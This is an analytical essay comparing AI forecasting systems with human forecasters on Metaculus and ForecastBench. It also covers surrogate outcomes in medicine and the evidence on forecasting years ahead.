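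Chai and colleagues prove that such rewards give the same training signal on average as the final outcome, with less noise, if the grades are calibrated to how well the forecasts will eventually score. A grade that rewards plausible writing would not meet this condition. Temporal-difference learning makes a similar tradeoff, reducing noise by relying on an estimate of the final outcome.

On 229 ForecastBench questions, the training lowered the model's Brier score from 0.192 to 0.151. On 126 Polymarket questions, the score fell from 0.162 to 0.147, still worse than the market's 0.134. A different training algorithm produced smaller gains. When the model worked without stages and received one grade for the whole attempt, the first algorithm made its Polymarket forecasts worse. The experiments don't include a comparison with the same model trained on outcomes, which would matter most here.

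Good reasoning and good forecasts may also be only loosely related. Before training their model, Chai and colleagues examined 150 attempts at 30 questions and found that attempts with reasoning errors picked the right outcome about as often as those without. They conclude that outcomes are a poor guide to reasoning. However, if reasoning errors made no difference to accuracy, removing them wouldn't improve forecasts, but 30 questions are too few to tell whether that is the case.

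*WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun et al., 2026) compared models' explanations with a reference set of events that later proved important. When models worked from memory, correct forecasts mentioned 5.1% of these events and incorrect ones 4.7%. When the models could also search dated news, the figures were 10.8% and 8.0%. Asking models to draw up a chain of causes helped them identify important events, but average accuracy was 64.4%, compared with 68.8% for search alone. Human reviewers accepted only 68% of the reference events they checked, and errors in the reference set could hide a stronger relationship between mentioning important events and forecasting correctly.

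### A surrogate that killed patients

Medicine has decades of experience with substitutes. A *surrogate* is an early measurement used in place of an outcome that arrives late, such as blood pressure in place of strokes. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for when a surrogate can replace the true outcome in a trial. A test of whether the treatment changes the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it changes the outcome. For this to hold, the surrogate must predict the outcome, and it must also capture the treatment's whole effect. If Z is the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome, the second condition is

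P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

In words, once a doctor knows the surrogate, learning which treatment the patient received says nothing more about the outcome.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows what can happen when this condition fails. Heart attack survivors often have extra heartbeats, and those with many are more likely to die. Doctors therefore prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats. The trial, which began in 1987, tested whether this saved lives. Patients first tried the drugs, and only those whose extra beats decreased enough were randomly assigned to a drug or a placebo.

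Encainide and flecainide had already reduced patients' extra heartbeats, the surrogate outcome. But over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The investigators stopped giving patients the two drugs in 1989. The drugs could trigger fatal heart rhythms, a risk that the count of extra beats didn't measure.

Extra heartbeats were still a useful warning sign in untreated patients, so a program could have safely used them just to estimate those patients' risk. But a program trained to choose drugs by how well they suppressed the extra beats would have learned to prescribe dangerous drugs, and faster feedback would have made it learn this sooner. Consistency between forecasts similarly predicted accuracy until somebody tried to improve consistency directly, though that failure was harmless.

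### Combining several early measurements

One measurement may miss a treatment's side effects, so researchers can combine many. The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty and Guido Imbens and the statistician Hyunseung Kang proposed a *surrogate index* in 2019. Researchers first use settled cases to learn how a set of early measurements S, together with background facts X, predicts the late outcome Y. The index is that prediction:

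h(S, X) = E[Y | S, X].

They then calculate the index for everyone in a new trial and estimate the long-term effect as the difference between the treated and untreated averages. For example, a heart drug might change blood pressure, cholesterol and kidney function within a year. If the ten-year risk estimated from past records is 8% for the treated group and 10% for the untreated group, the estimated effect is a reduction of 2 percentage points, available nine years before the trial's actual ten-year results.

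The estimate depends on three assumptions. The treated and untreated groups must be comparable, which random assignment ensures. The early measurements must capture the treatment's whole effect, as in Prentice's condition. The relation between early measurements and late outcomes must be the same in the new trial as in the old records. If the heart drug also had an unmeasured side effect that added 3 points of risk, it would actually raise risk by 1 point, and the index would have the wrong sign.

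Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California. Employment in the first year and a half was enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over nine years, with a standard error 35% smaller than that of the direct estimate. This is encouraging, but early employment is an unusually good surrogate because it is part of the outcome being estimated, whereas a count of extra heartbeats is not part of survival.

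### When a substitute shortens the wait

A substitute shortens the wait if improving it also improves the outcome. To check this, researchers have to train a model on the substitute and then test the model against real outcomes. A correlation between the two isn't enough, because training can produce ways of raising the score that didn't exist when researchers measured the correlation. Chai and colleagues could run this check because their test questions resolved quickly. For outcomes ten years away, developers must either test on old cases or assume that a substitute that works over weeks also works over years.

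Developers can reduce the risk by using both early substitutes and late outcomes as feedback. If outcomes take a year to arrive, developers could revise a system every week using market prices or graded reasoning, and check each year's outcomes for signs that it has learned the wrong thing. This would allow about fifty revisions a year instead of one, but an error in the substitute could persist through all fifty before developers could detect it from the outcomes.

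Substitutes therefore give the feedback-loop explanation a limited defence. To make the explanation testable, its supporters would have to name the quick signal before AI improves at a slow task, since almost any task has some early measurement they could credit afterwards. Success with a substitute would also partly support the outcomes version of the data-abundance explanation, because researchers need cases with known outcomes to fit a surrogate index or check whether a market's prices are accurate.

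## AI systems against skilled human forecasters

Forecasting tournaments provide the longest public record of AI improving at a task whose results arrive late. Since 2024, Metaculus has given the same questions to AI systems and professional forecasters before the outcomes were known, so the AI systems could not have seen the answers.

### The Metaculus bot tournaments

Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a forecasting tournament that opened in January 2026 for *bots*, programs that developers build to research questions and submit forecasts without human help. In total, 173 bots took part, and a new question opened every two hours. Just over half of the questions had yes-or-no answers. Most of the rest had numerical answers, such as the average US petrol price in April, and some had a list of options.

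Metaculus chose about a third of the questions at random and also gave them to ten professionals with excellent records on its platform. The professionals could read and discuss each other's forecasts, but the bots couldn't see those forecasts. The professionals had three days to answer, and the bots answered in the last hour and a half of that period, so the bots' news was at least as recent as the professionals'.

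The main comparison is between a team of ten bots and a team of ten skilled human forecasters. Metaculus chose the bots by their results on questions that weren't used in the comparison, because choosing the bots that did best on the compared questions would have included some that were just lucky. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts.

Metaculus compares the teams using its logarithmic score, here called the *head-to-head score*. If the bots give an event the probability b and the professionals give it p, the score is

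100 ln(b / p) if the event happens, and 100 ln((1 − b) / (1 − p)) if it doesn't.

A positive score means the bots did better than the professionals. If the bots put an event at 80% and the professionals put it at 70%, the bots score +13 if it happens and −41 if it doesn't. On yes-or-no questions, an average of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability 82% as high as the professionals did, and an average of −1 means 99% as high.

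| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

For the summer season, which had 274 bots, Wilson reports a p-value of 0.935. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear by chance 93.5% of the time. The interval in the last row is derived from that p-value. The summer result is closer to zero than the spring result, but its interval is wider, so it is less precise. The change between the two seasons could easily be chance (p = 0.784).

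Over the first four seasons, the bots showed no clear improvement relative to the professionals, and Metaculus says their true score might have been about −15 throughout. By the next comparison with professionals, in spring 2026, the gap had nearly closed.

Two teams can forecast differently even when the average difference between their scores is near zero. In spring, the professionals did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. This can happen when one side gives more extreme probabilities. Suppose the true chance of some events is 90%, and the professionals say 95% while the bots say 90%. The bots lose 5 points each time an event happens and gain 69 each time one doesn't. The professionals win nine questions in ten, but the bots score about 2 points more per question on average.

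Ninety-nine questions are also too few to detect a small difference in skill. Judging by the spread of the spring scores, a true gap of 1.25 points would reach twice its standard error only after about 840 shared questions, or more than eight seasons of 99 questions each.

Individual professionals still do better than individual bots. Nine of the ten professionals outscored every bot in spring, and four did so in summer. The summer result is more impressive because there were 274 bots and only ten professionals, which gave the bots far more chances of a lucky top score. But Metaculus ranks individuals by total points, which penalises bots that miss questions. In spring, the bot Preseen-Chestnut came fifteenth by total, but would have placed fifth by its average of 23.2 points on the 71 shared questions it answered.

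Combining the forecasts of a few bots improves the score, but adding weaker bots lowers it. In spring, the best bot scored −4.5 against the professional team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is open to anyone and ranks people and bots together. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that people took the first two places in the final standings for spring 2026, and an AI system from the company Preseen came third. That Cup had about fifty questions.

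On August 20, with the summer Cup still under way, a bot called laertes led with 661 points. Two people followed with 621 and 588, then the bots cassi with 557 and manticAI with 533. Bots held five of the top ten places, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). A year earlier, de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, had argued that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. The fall Cup ends on January 1, 2027.

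These rankings are weaker evidence than the team comparison because they reward people and bots for answering many questions. A simple bot that Metaculus runs came 33rd among 1,130 people in the spring Cup, according to Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026). It was also 33rd among the 54 who had answered more than three quarters of the questions. It therefore finished ahead of everyone who answered fewer, and some of them may have been better forecasters. De Neufville compares the Cup to an exhibition match for a similar reason.

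### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench instead compares each new AI system with forecasts that 39 superforecasters made in July 2024. Each round has 250 *dataset questions* and 250 *market questions*. A program creates the dataset questions, like the one about protests in Niger, by filling in templates from databases of conflicts, economic figures, share prices and Wikipedia pages. The market questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, come from four forecasting platforms. For each market question, forecasters receive the platform's probability, or price, as it stood ten days before their answers are due.

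The superforecasters and the newer AI systems answered different questions, so the benchmark has to adjust for difficulty. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, explains how it does this for market questions. If f is the forecast, m the market price on the day forecasts are due, and o the outcome (1 or 0), the adjusted score is

(f − o)² − (m − o)².

The adjusted score is the forecaster's Brier score minus the market's. If a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.9, the market price is 0.8 and the event happens, the adjusted score is 0.01 − 0.04 = −0.03. A negative score means the forecaster did better than the market. Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from how well forecasters did on them.

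Since March 2026 the leaderboard has shown a *Brier Index*, on which higher is better. Always answering 50% scores about 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. For market questions, if d is a forecaster's average adjusted score and C is the market's average Brier score, the index is

100 × (1 − √(d + C)).

In August 2026 the superforecasters' d was −0.0173 and C was 0.0769, which gives an index of 75.6. The overall ranking weights market and dataset questions equally. By that month, 57 of the superforecasters' market questions and 521 of their dataset questions had settled, so half of their overall score depends on the 57 market questions.

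A new AI system appears in the main ranking only after 50 days, because earlier rankings are too unstable. Even at 50 days, only about 70% of the systems in the top quarter on market questions stay there as more questions settle. A preliminary ranking based on dataset questions alone usually appears after about ten days.

### From a clear gap to likely parity

In October 2025 the best language model had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). In April 2026 the superforecasters still led on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8 on the Brier Index, according to *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions. AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May.

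In July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably reached overall parity with superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. On the preliminary ranking of dataset questions, 17 submissions were ahead of the superforecasters.

The announcement relies on tests of whether each system's accuracy differed from the superforecasters'. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two systems from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None is small enough to rule out equal accuracy. But a test can miss a real difference if there are too few questions, so these p-values are weaker evidence of parity than a narrow confidence interval around zero for the difference in accuracy would be. The institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being better.

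### The 2024 baseline

Good Judgment objected within days in *Not So Fast*, which points out that the AI systems keep improving while the human forecasts date from a single round in 2024. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their answers. In earlier experiments, teams of forecasters outperformed individuals.

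The difficulty adjustment answers part of this objection. Dominus checked whether the superforecasters had been unlucky in their mix of questions and found that correcting for it changed their score by only 0.0006. The benchmark also uses the median of their forecasts, which is usually more accurate than the forecast of any one member. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* argued that comparing a single AI model with this median is unfair to the model.

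The Metaculus tournaments come closer than either point to showing how well superforecasters would do if they worked together today, because the professionals answer new questions each season and discuss them as they go. The professionals led by a large margin up to mid-2025, but their lead had almost disappeared in the spring 2026 result, which Metaculus published in September. Good Judgment had cited the tournaments in its favour in July, before that result was published, saying that the professionals had led every time "by a large margin".

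One advantage of measuring AI improvement against human forecasts from 2024 is that those forecasts are fixed. Top human forecasters now use AI for their own research, as de Neufville notes, so they benefit from the same progress as the bots. If both improve together, the gap between them will understate how much AI has improved.

The published index can still be misleading, because C changes as new questions settle. C rose 37% between April and August 2026, which lowered the superforecasters' index from 80.3 to 75.6 even though their forecasts had not changed. A comparison with the market price removes this effect.

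| Market questions | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Index of the market price on the due date | 76.3 | 72.3 |
| Index of the superforecasters | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| Index of the best AI system | 75.8 | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters' adjusted Brier score | −0.017 | −0.017 |
| Best AI system's adjusted Brier score | about +0.002 | −0.022 |

The best AI system's index rose by less than a point, but its adjusted score improved by about 0.024, which is more than the superforecasters' lead over the market. Some of this improvement may be luck, since Cassi's 95% interval is −0.040 to −0.006.

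The institute has planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026. Until its results are available, the comparison still rests on the 2024 forecasts.

### Questions that suit machines

A person who has to forecast the number of protests in Niger and hundreds of similar figures will soon get tired. A language model can look up each figure's history and calculate how often it has risen by 10%. The institute accepts that dataset questions may favour AI for this reason and considers market questions the better test of judgment.

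Good Judgment replies that many market questions are similar. A forecaster can answer the one about Messi and Ronaldo largely from sports statistics, and another about whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record largely from climate data. Good Judgment's own clients ask about new geopolitical situations and emerging risks, where data is scarce. It has not found language models to be as good as superforecasters on these questions, although it describes the sample as small and has a commercial interest in the answer.

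About half of the benchmark's market questions also had a price within 5 percentage points of 0% or 100%, which leaves little room to improve on the market. If a market correctly gives events a 3% chance, its average Brier score on them is 0.029, so even a forecaster who knew every outcome could improve on it by only 0.029. Dominus found that forecasters did best relative to the market where the price was closest to 50%.

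The Metaculus results give some support to the idea that AI systems are better suited to numerical questions. In spring 2026 the bot team led the professionals by 3.5 points on numerical questions but trailed by 2.5 points on yes-or-no questions and 5.0 on multiple-choice questions. However, there were only 27 numerical and nine multiple-choice questions. The bots had also improved a great deal on both numerical and yes-or-no questions since a year earlier, when they trailed by 23 and 15 points respectively.

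Conditional questions, which ask what will happen if some other event occurs first, are harder for AI, and neither contest tests them much.

### Beating the market price

Many teams submit many systems to ForecastBench, which makes it more likely that one will look good by luck. Dominus compared 527 entries, each with at least 50 settled market questions, against the market price. After a statistical correction for the number of tests, 442 were worse than the market and none was better.

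Without the correction, two entries, Cassi (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median (p = 0.017), were significantly better. Most of the 527 entries were too far behind the market for luck to have put them ahead, but about 90 were close enough. Even if none of those 90 had a real advantage, about two would have passed the uncorrected test by chance.

Dominus argues that the results for Cassi and the superforecasters still deserve attention because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This is convincing for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's human standard since 2024, but less so for Cassi. The institute mentioned Cassi in July because it led the ranking, and Dominus's August test probably included many of the same questions. If so, a system that led the ranking partly by luck would also pass Dominus's test.

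Dominus also describes the test as a comparison with the price forecasters were shown, but the test uses the adjusted score, which is based on the price ten days later. The later price is more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 compared with 0.084, so a system that copied the price it was given would seem worse than the market. On the published index, 69 of 273 entries scored higher than such a system would. Dominus did not test how many of those 69 could be due to luck. The analysis therefore shows that no entry reliably beat the later price, but some may well have improved on the one they were shown.

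The institute ran its own models on the same questions with and without the market price. They scored 51.5 on the Brier Index without it, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. Good Judgment notes that the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. The superforecasters had the prices too, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

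AI and people therefore started from the same information on market questions, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But the scores are weaker evidence of how well AI can forecast alone, because a market price combines the judgments of many people, and a model that starts from it only needs to decide when to deviate.

Good Judgment summarises a related Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions since November 2024. An AI system did as well as the market, but according to its explanations, it relied heavily on market-based forecasts. Before the September 2025 meeting, the superforecasters were certain of a cut, while the market gave it a little over 90% and the AI somewhat less. The superforecasters were right, but a correct forecast of 100% has a Brier score only 0.006 better than one of 92%. The Federal Reserve also holds only eight scheduled meetings a year, so the test covered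 too few decisions to separate skill from luck.

### Better models on a fixed prompt

The three explanations of uneven progress imply different reasons for the bots' improvement. If the bots improved mainly because of general models that were never trained to forecast, skills probably carried over from other tasks. If they improved because of training on settled questions, the supply of known outcomes probably mattered more. Developers could also have improved the *scaffold*, the program around a model that makes it search, reason in steps and combine several forecasts.

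Metaculus's own bots help isolate the models' contribution because their instructions have stayed nearly the same since 2024. Each bot searches the news, gives the results to a language model, asks it for five forecasts and combines them. The instructions tell the model to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one way the question could resolve yes and one way it could resolve no.

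In spring 2026, Metaculus ran 65 of these bots. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored highest, with an average of 11.3 points relative to the others. OpenAI's older o3, which had competed in the second quarter of 2025, came fourth with 8.5, and their uncertainty intervals overlap widely. With these simple instructions, newer models were therefore only slightly better than o3, or possibly no better.

More time to reason made a clearer difference. Metaculus ran eight models in two versions each, and the version that reasoned for longer did better in all eight pairs. GPT-5.1, for example, scored 11.3 with longer reasoning and 4.6 with shorter reasoning. If extra reasoning had no effect and the pairs were independent, the chance of this result would be 1 in 256, but the pairs are not fully independent because they answered the same questions.

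### Better scaffolds

The simple bots fell behind those with more elaborate scaffolds. The table shows where Metaculus's best simple bot ranked among bots each season.

| Season | Model | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | GPT-4o | 4th |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | o1-preview | 6th |
| First quarter 2025 | o1 | 1st |
| Second quarter 2025 | o3 | 2nd of 96 |
| Fall 2025 | Not named | 14th of 134 |
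| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.1 | 18th of 173 |

In early 2025, Wilson and Bash concluded that the choice of model mattered most and that a scaffold added little. They also noted that most other developers had avoided o1 because of its cost, so the simple bot that used o1 may have come first only because it had a better model. By fall 2025 nearly everyone was using the best available models, and Metaculus' *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey* found that scaffolds made a much larger difference than before.

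Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) estimates that a good scaffold improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models, but only if the model is already strong. In November, Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) put general models about six months behind specialised forecasting systems, a similar figure. If scaffolds added almost nothing in mid-2025 and the equivalent of nine months' progress by spring 2026, they contributed about as much over that period as the new models did. This estimate is rough because the simple bots' high rankings in early 2025 may understate what scaffolds could have added then.

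Good scaffolds have a lot in common, including searching for information and drawing on several forecasts. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring bot tournament, runs several searches at once, takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle a question, has another program read them, and combines repeated forecasts. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information on each, and gets forecasts from several models. Another model then examines their reasoning and produces the final forecast.

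Nobody has shown which of these parts matters. Metaculus surveyed 58 developers after the spring tournament and tested 33 features of their bots. None had a statistically significant effect after correction for the number of tests. Using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to make the final forecast had the strongest correlation with success, at 0.42. Eleven bots that used the same model with different search set-ups had similar scores.

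### The small role of training on outcomes

Training on questions whose outcomes are known improves forecasts in experiments, but few of the leading tournament systems clearly depend on it. Seven of the ten developers with the best bots in spring 2026 were hobbyists. They used the general models that companies such as OpenAI sell, and training a model of that quality would be far beyond most hobbyists' budgets.

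There are exceptions. Three submissions from Torchcast, a company that uses its own models alongside commercial ones, topped ForecastBench's preliminary ranking in July. Lightning Rod's *AI Reaches Human Superforecaster Range* (2026) reports a strong ForecastBench result for the company's own small forecasting model. Mantic, which has also trained a model on settled questions, came fourth in the spring bot tournament. These companies also have good scaffolds, so to measure what the training added in a tournament, a company would have to enter the same system with and without it.

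OpenAI and its competitors may also have trained their general models on settled forecasting questions. They rarely publish the details of their training, so we can't rule out that learning from outcomes helped even the bots with fixed instructions.

### Comparing the record with the explanations

The best sign of transfer in these tournaments is that models forecast better when they reason longer. Developers teach models to reason at length largely on mathematics and programming problems, whose answers can be checked quickly. But the improvement does not show that models could have learned to forecast this well from quickly checked tasks alone.

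Transfer also took time to appear. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 were major advances in mathematics and programming, and both competed in the first half of 2025, yet the bot team was no closer to the professionals than before. This lag is consistent with the strict reading. However, the bots later reached near parity, even though questions took about as long to settle in 2026 as they had in 2024, so a constant delay can't by itself explain both the early lack of progress and the later gains.

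The task-horizon explanation fits that sudden change better. The best models' horizon rose from about two hours in September 2025 to about 12 hours a few months later. If a professional forecast takes several hours of work, AI would have gone from usually failing at such a task to usually succeeding during this period. De Neufville says a language model can do research in half an hour that would take a person a week. But nobody has published how long the professionals worked, so this fit could be a coincidence.

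The evidence on data abundance is mixed. AI kept improving at forecasting as the number of settled questions grew, as the outcomes version predicts, but most of the successful hobbyists probably didn't train on those questions. The text version doesn't easily explain forecasts about AI itself. Few subjects receive more coverage, yet Alexander reports that both people and AI systems have underestimated AI progress every year. Alexander's example is a forecast from summer 2026 that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the seven Millennium Problems in mathematics before the end of the year. Coverage alone evidently doesn't make a subject easy to forecast, although AI's rapid change could outweigh the benefits of coverage here.

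Feedback is important for improving scaffolds. Developers can change their bots during a season, and Metaculus runs a smaller tournament every two weeks. When asked for advice, developers recommended testing changes on real settled questions and keeping detailed records of what a bot did. Between mid-2024 and the end of summer 2026, developers saw the results of seven full seasons. If every question had taken a year to settle, they would have seen the results of only the first few.

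That supports the feedback-loop explanation more for people who revise programs than for models in training. It also shows why the tournaments are a weak test of delay. The spring 2026 questions all settled by the end of May, within five months of the first forecasts, and ForecastBench ranks a system after 50 days. Developers have therefore been choosing models and scaffolds by how well they forecast the next few months, and a system that does this well might still forecast the next few years poorly.

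## Questions that take years to settle

The effect of a longer wait is easiest to see when questions differ only in their resolution date, as ForecastBench's questions about protests in Niger do.

### Why falling accuracy is not enough

Everyone finds distant events harder to predict, so AI forecasts for next year will be worse than those for next week even if delay has no effect on AI progress. On the strict reading of Wei's argument, AI should also fall further behind skilled people as the wait for an outcome grows, unless slow feedback holds people back just as much.

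Comparing people and AI on identical questions removes the part of the score that nobody can control. If an event's true chance is p, the AI's forecast is a and the person's is h, the expected difference between their Brier scores is

(a − p)² − (h − p)².

The p(1 − p) term from the earlier formula cancels out of the difference. But the difference can still be misleading, because on long-range questions even the best forecasters may do little better than someone who gives every question the same probability. In this invented example, the AI's deficit halves while its relative performance gets worse.

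| Wait | Constant forecast | People | AI | AI's deficit | AI's improvement on the constant forecast, as a share of people's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 80% |
| One year | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 50% |

### Scores by length of wait

ForecastBench is designed for this comparison, but its main published results combine forecasts over different time horizons. In the first round, Karger and colleagues pooled forecasts for 7, 30, 90 and 180 days ahead. On 422 such forecasts from dataset questions, the superforecasters' median had a Brier score of 0.118 (lower is better), against 0.138 for the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The pooled scores don't show whether the 0.02 gap was larger at 180 days than at seven.

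The one-year answers to that round arrived in July 2025. The three-year answers will arrive in July 2027 and the ten-year answers in 2034. Of the superforecasters' 521 settled dataset forecasts, about 100 are probably one-year forecasts. Anyone could use the published forecasts to compare superforecasters with the models of 2024 at each date, but 100 questions per date is too few to detect a small change. If the difference between the two scores on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.15, the deficit would have to change by about 0.04 between two dates, double the whole deficit in 2024, for the change to reach twice its standard error.

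Economic surveys do report separate results for each range. Every quarter, the European Central Bank asks professional forecasters about inflation, core inflation (which leaves out food and energy), growth and unemployment in the euro area. In *Prompting for Policy*, Iadisernia and Camassa (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o answer 50 past rounds of the survey using the bank's latest press release and the economic data available at the time. The table gives the average error in percentage points across the four quantities.

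| Forecast for | Survey rounds | GPT-4o | Economists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current year | 2013–2023 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Next year | 2013–2023 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Two years ahead | 2013–2023 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| About five years ahead | 2013–2023 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Current year | 2024–2025 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Next year | 2024–2025 | 0.22 | 0.23 |

GPT-4o and the economists both made errors about four times as large five years ahead as in the current year, and GPT-4o did not fall behind on the distant forecasts. However, its training text covers most of the years it was forecasting in the first four rows, and exposure to the outcomes would help most with distant forecasts. The prompts apparently also included the economists' earlier median forecasts. Five years ahead, the two were equally accurate on inflation in 84% of rounds, which may only mean that GPT-4o repeated the economists' usual answer. Exposure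 to the outcomes is less of a concern for the 2024–2025 rounds, but there are only six of them, with results for just the two nearest years.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' forecasts with prices on the prediction market Kalshi at several times before each event settled. Several leading models beat the market when the outcome was far off, but the market overtook them as the outcome approached. The strict reading predicts the opposite. However, 76% of the 1,367 events were sports, most of which settle quickly, and the models could see the market price when forecasting. Near the end, traders can also react to a game as it happens, so the market's late advantage may come from fresher information.

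The effect of timing can also differ from model to model. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) compares models with the consensus of economists surveyed by Bloomberg in the days before official figures come out. A score of zero means a model did as well as the consensus. When the researchers scored the median of each model's forecasts at a one-day range instead of its final forecast, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from −0.029 to −0.132, while GPT-5's barely changed. A test of long waits would therefore need several models, since one model's result could fail to hold for others.

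None of these studies isolates the effect of delay. To do that, a study would have people and AI systems forecast the same questions on the same day, at horizons from a week to several years, without seeing market prices. It would repeat this every year with the newest systems and measure how much they had improved at each horizon. If the strict reading is right, improvement will be slower at longer horizons, even after allowing for how predictable the events are. ForecastBench could become such a study, but the one-year results of the superforecaster round planned for fall 2026 won't arrive until fall 2027.

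### New systems have only short waits behind them

A ranking can use only questions that have settled, so a new system's first scores come entirely from questions that settle quickly. The table shows this effect for ForecastBench's settlement dates, assuming each date has the same number of questions.

| Time since the forecasts | Dates that have settled | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 7 days | 7 days |
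| 50 days | 7 and 30 days | 19 days |
| 100 days | 7, 30 and 90 days | 42 days |
| 200 days | 7, 30, 90 and 180 days | 77 days |
| 400 days | All of these and 365 days | 134 days |

A system enters the main ranking after 50 days. By then, its dataset questions have taken less than three weeks to settle on average, while the superforecasters' score includes questions that took a year.

ForecastBench's difficulty adjustment can correct for questions that are harder for everyone, but not for a human advantage that appears only on distant questions. Suppose AI matches people on questions up to six months out and is 0.02 worse at a year. A ranking after 50 days would show no gap. Even after 400 days, the one-year questions would make up only a fifth of the dataset total, so the gap would appear as 0.004.

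Early rankings have been unstable. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models were ahead of the superforecasters in the preliminary ranking, but by mid-April three of them had fallen behind as more questions settled. Good Judgment attributes this to noise in a small sample. The models may also have been weaker on the questions that settled later, which had longer waits, but a combined score can't separate the two causes.

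For market questions, Karger and colleagues originally reduced the bias by scoring unsettled forecasts against the latest crowd forecast. This lets distant questions count towards the ranking before they settle, but it would penalise a system that was right when the crowd was wrong. Good Judgment has called for a new contest with questions across different time ranges.

Separating scores by how long questions take to resolve also leaves fewer questions in each group, which makes comparisons between forecasters less reliable. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) cites a calculation that in a tournament of 50 questions, a forecaster with substantial random errors would still beat a perfect forecaster 24% of the time.

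### How well people forecast years ahead

There is surprisingly little evidence of how accurately people forecast ten or more years ahead. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* reports that Luke Muehlhauser looked for such evidence in 2019 but learned little from the past forecasts he found. Many were too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 without saying what would count as one. Others were precise, such as a 1980 forecast that world population would reach 6.35 billion by 2000, but they rarely came with a probability. Without probabilities, nobody can tell a forecaster who was confidently wrong from one who thought the event only slightly more likely than not.

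Most past studies also didn't compare the forecasters against a simple baseline. Someone who only predicts that slow trends will continue may be right most of the time without any special skill.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided many of these problems by asking experts precise questions about politics and economics, mostly 1, 3, 5, 10 or 25 years ahead. When he published his results in 2005, few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had reached their target dates. Muehlhauser found that the experts' accuracy had declined towards chance by less than he had assumed, although people often cite the study as showing that expert accuracy falls to chance within five years.

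Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues later scored some of the longer forecasts in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023). Over periods of up to 25 years, specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster over time on subjects where specialists had no advantage in shorter-range forecasts.

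In some data, long-range forecasts seem to be more accurate than short-range ones. Rethink Priorities analysed 47,548 predictions from PredictionBook, a website where hobbyists record forecasts on questions they write themselves.

| Wait | Brier score | Score if the forecasts had been perfectly calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 0.162 | 0.138 |
| 1–3 years | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| 3–5 years | 0.149 | 0.126 |
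| Over 5 years | 0.140 | 0.118 |

The forecasts for more than five years ahead look the most accurate, probably because people asked easier questions about the distant future. Forecasters also gave more extreme probabilities for these questions (last column), which makes sense if many of the events were plainly unlikely. A forecaster who knows that an event has a 10% chance expects a score of 0.09, compared with 0.21 for an event with a 30% chance.

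A change in the mix of questions can reverse the overall trend, an effect known as *Simpson's paradox*. Suppose forecasters' scores, where lower is better, go from 0.08 at short range to 0.10 at long range on easy questions, and from 0.20 to 0.23 on hard ones. They do worse at long range on both kinds. But if 80% of the short-range questions are hard and 80% of the long-range ones are easy, the average improves from 0.176 to 0.126. Rethink Priorities points to evidence that this happened on PredictionBook. On Metaculus, the crowd forecast did worse at longer ranges, as one would expect, scoring 0.151 for waits under a year and nearly 0.17 for longer ones.

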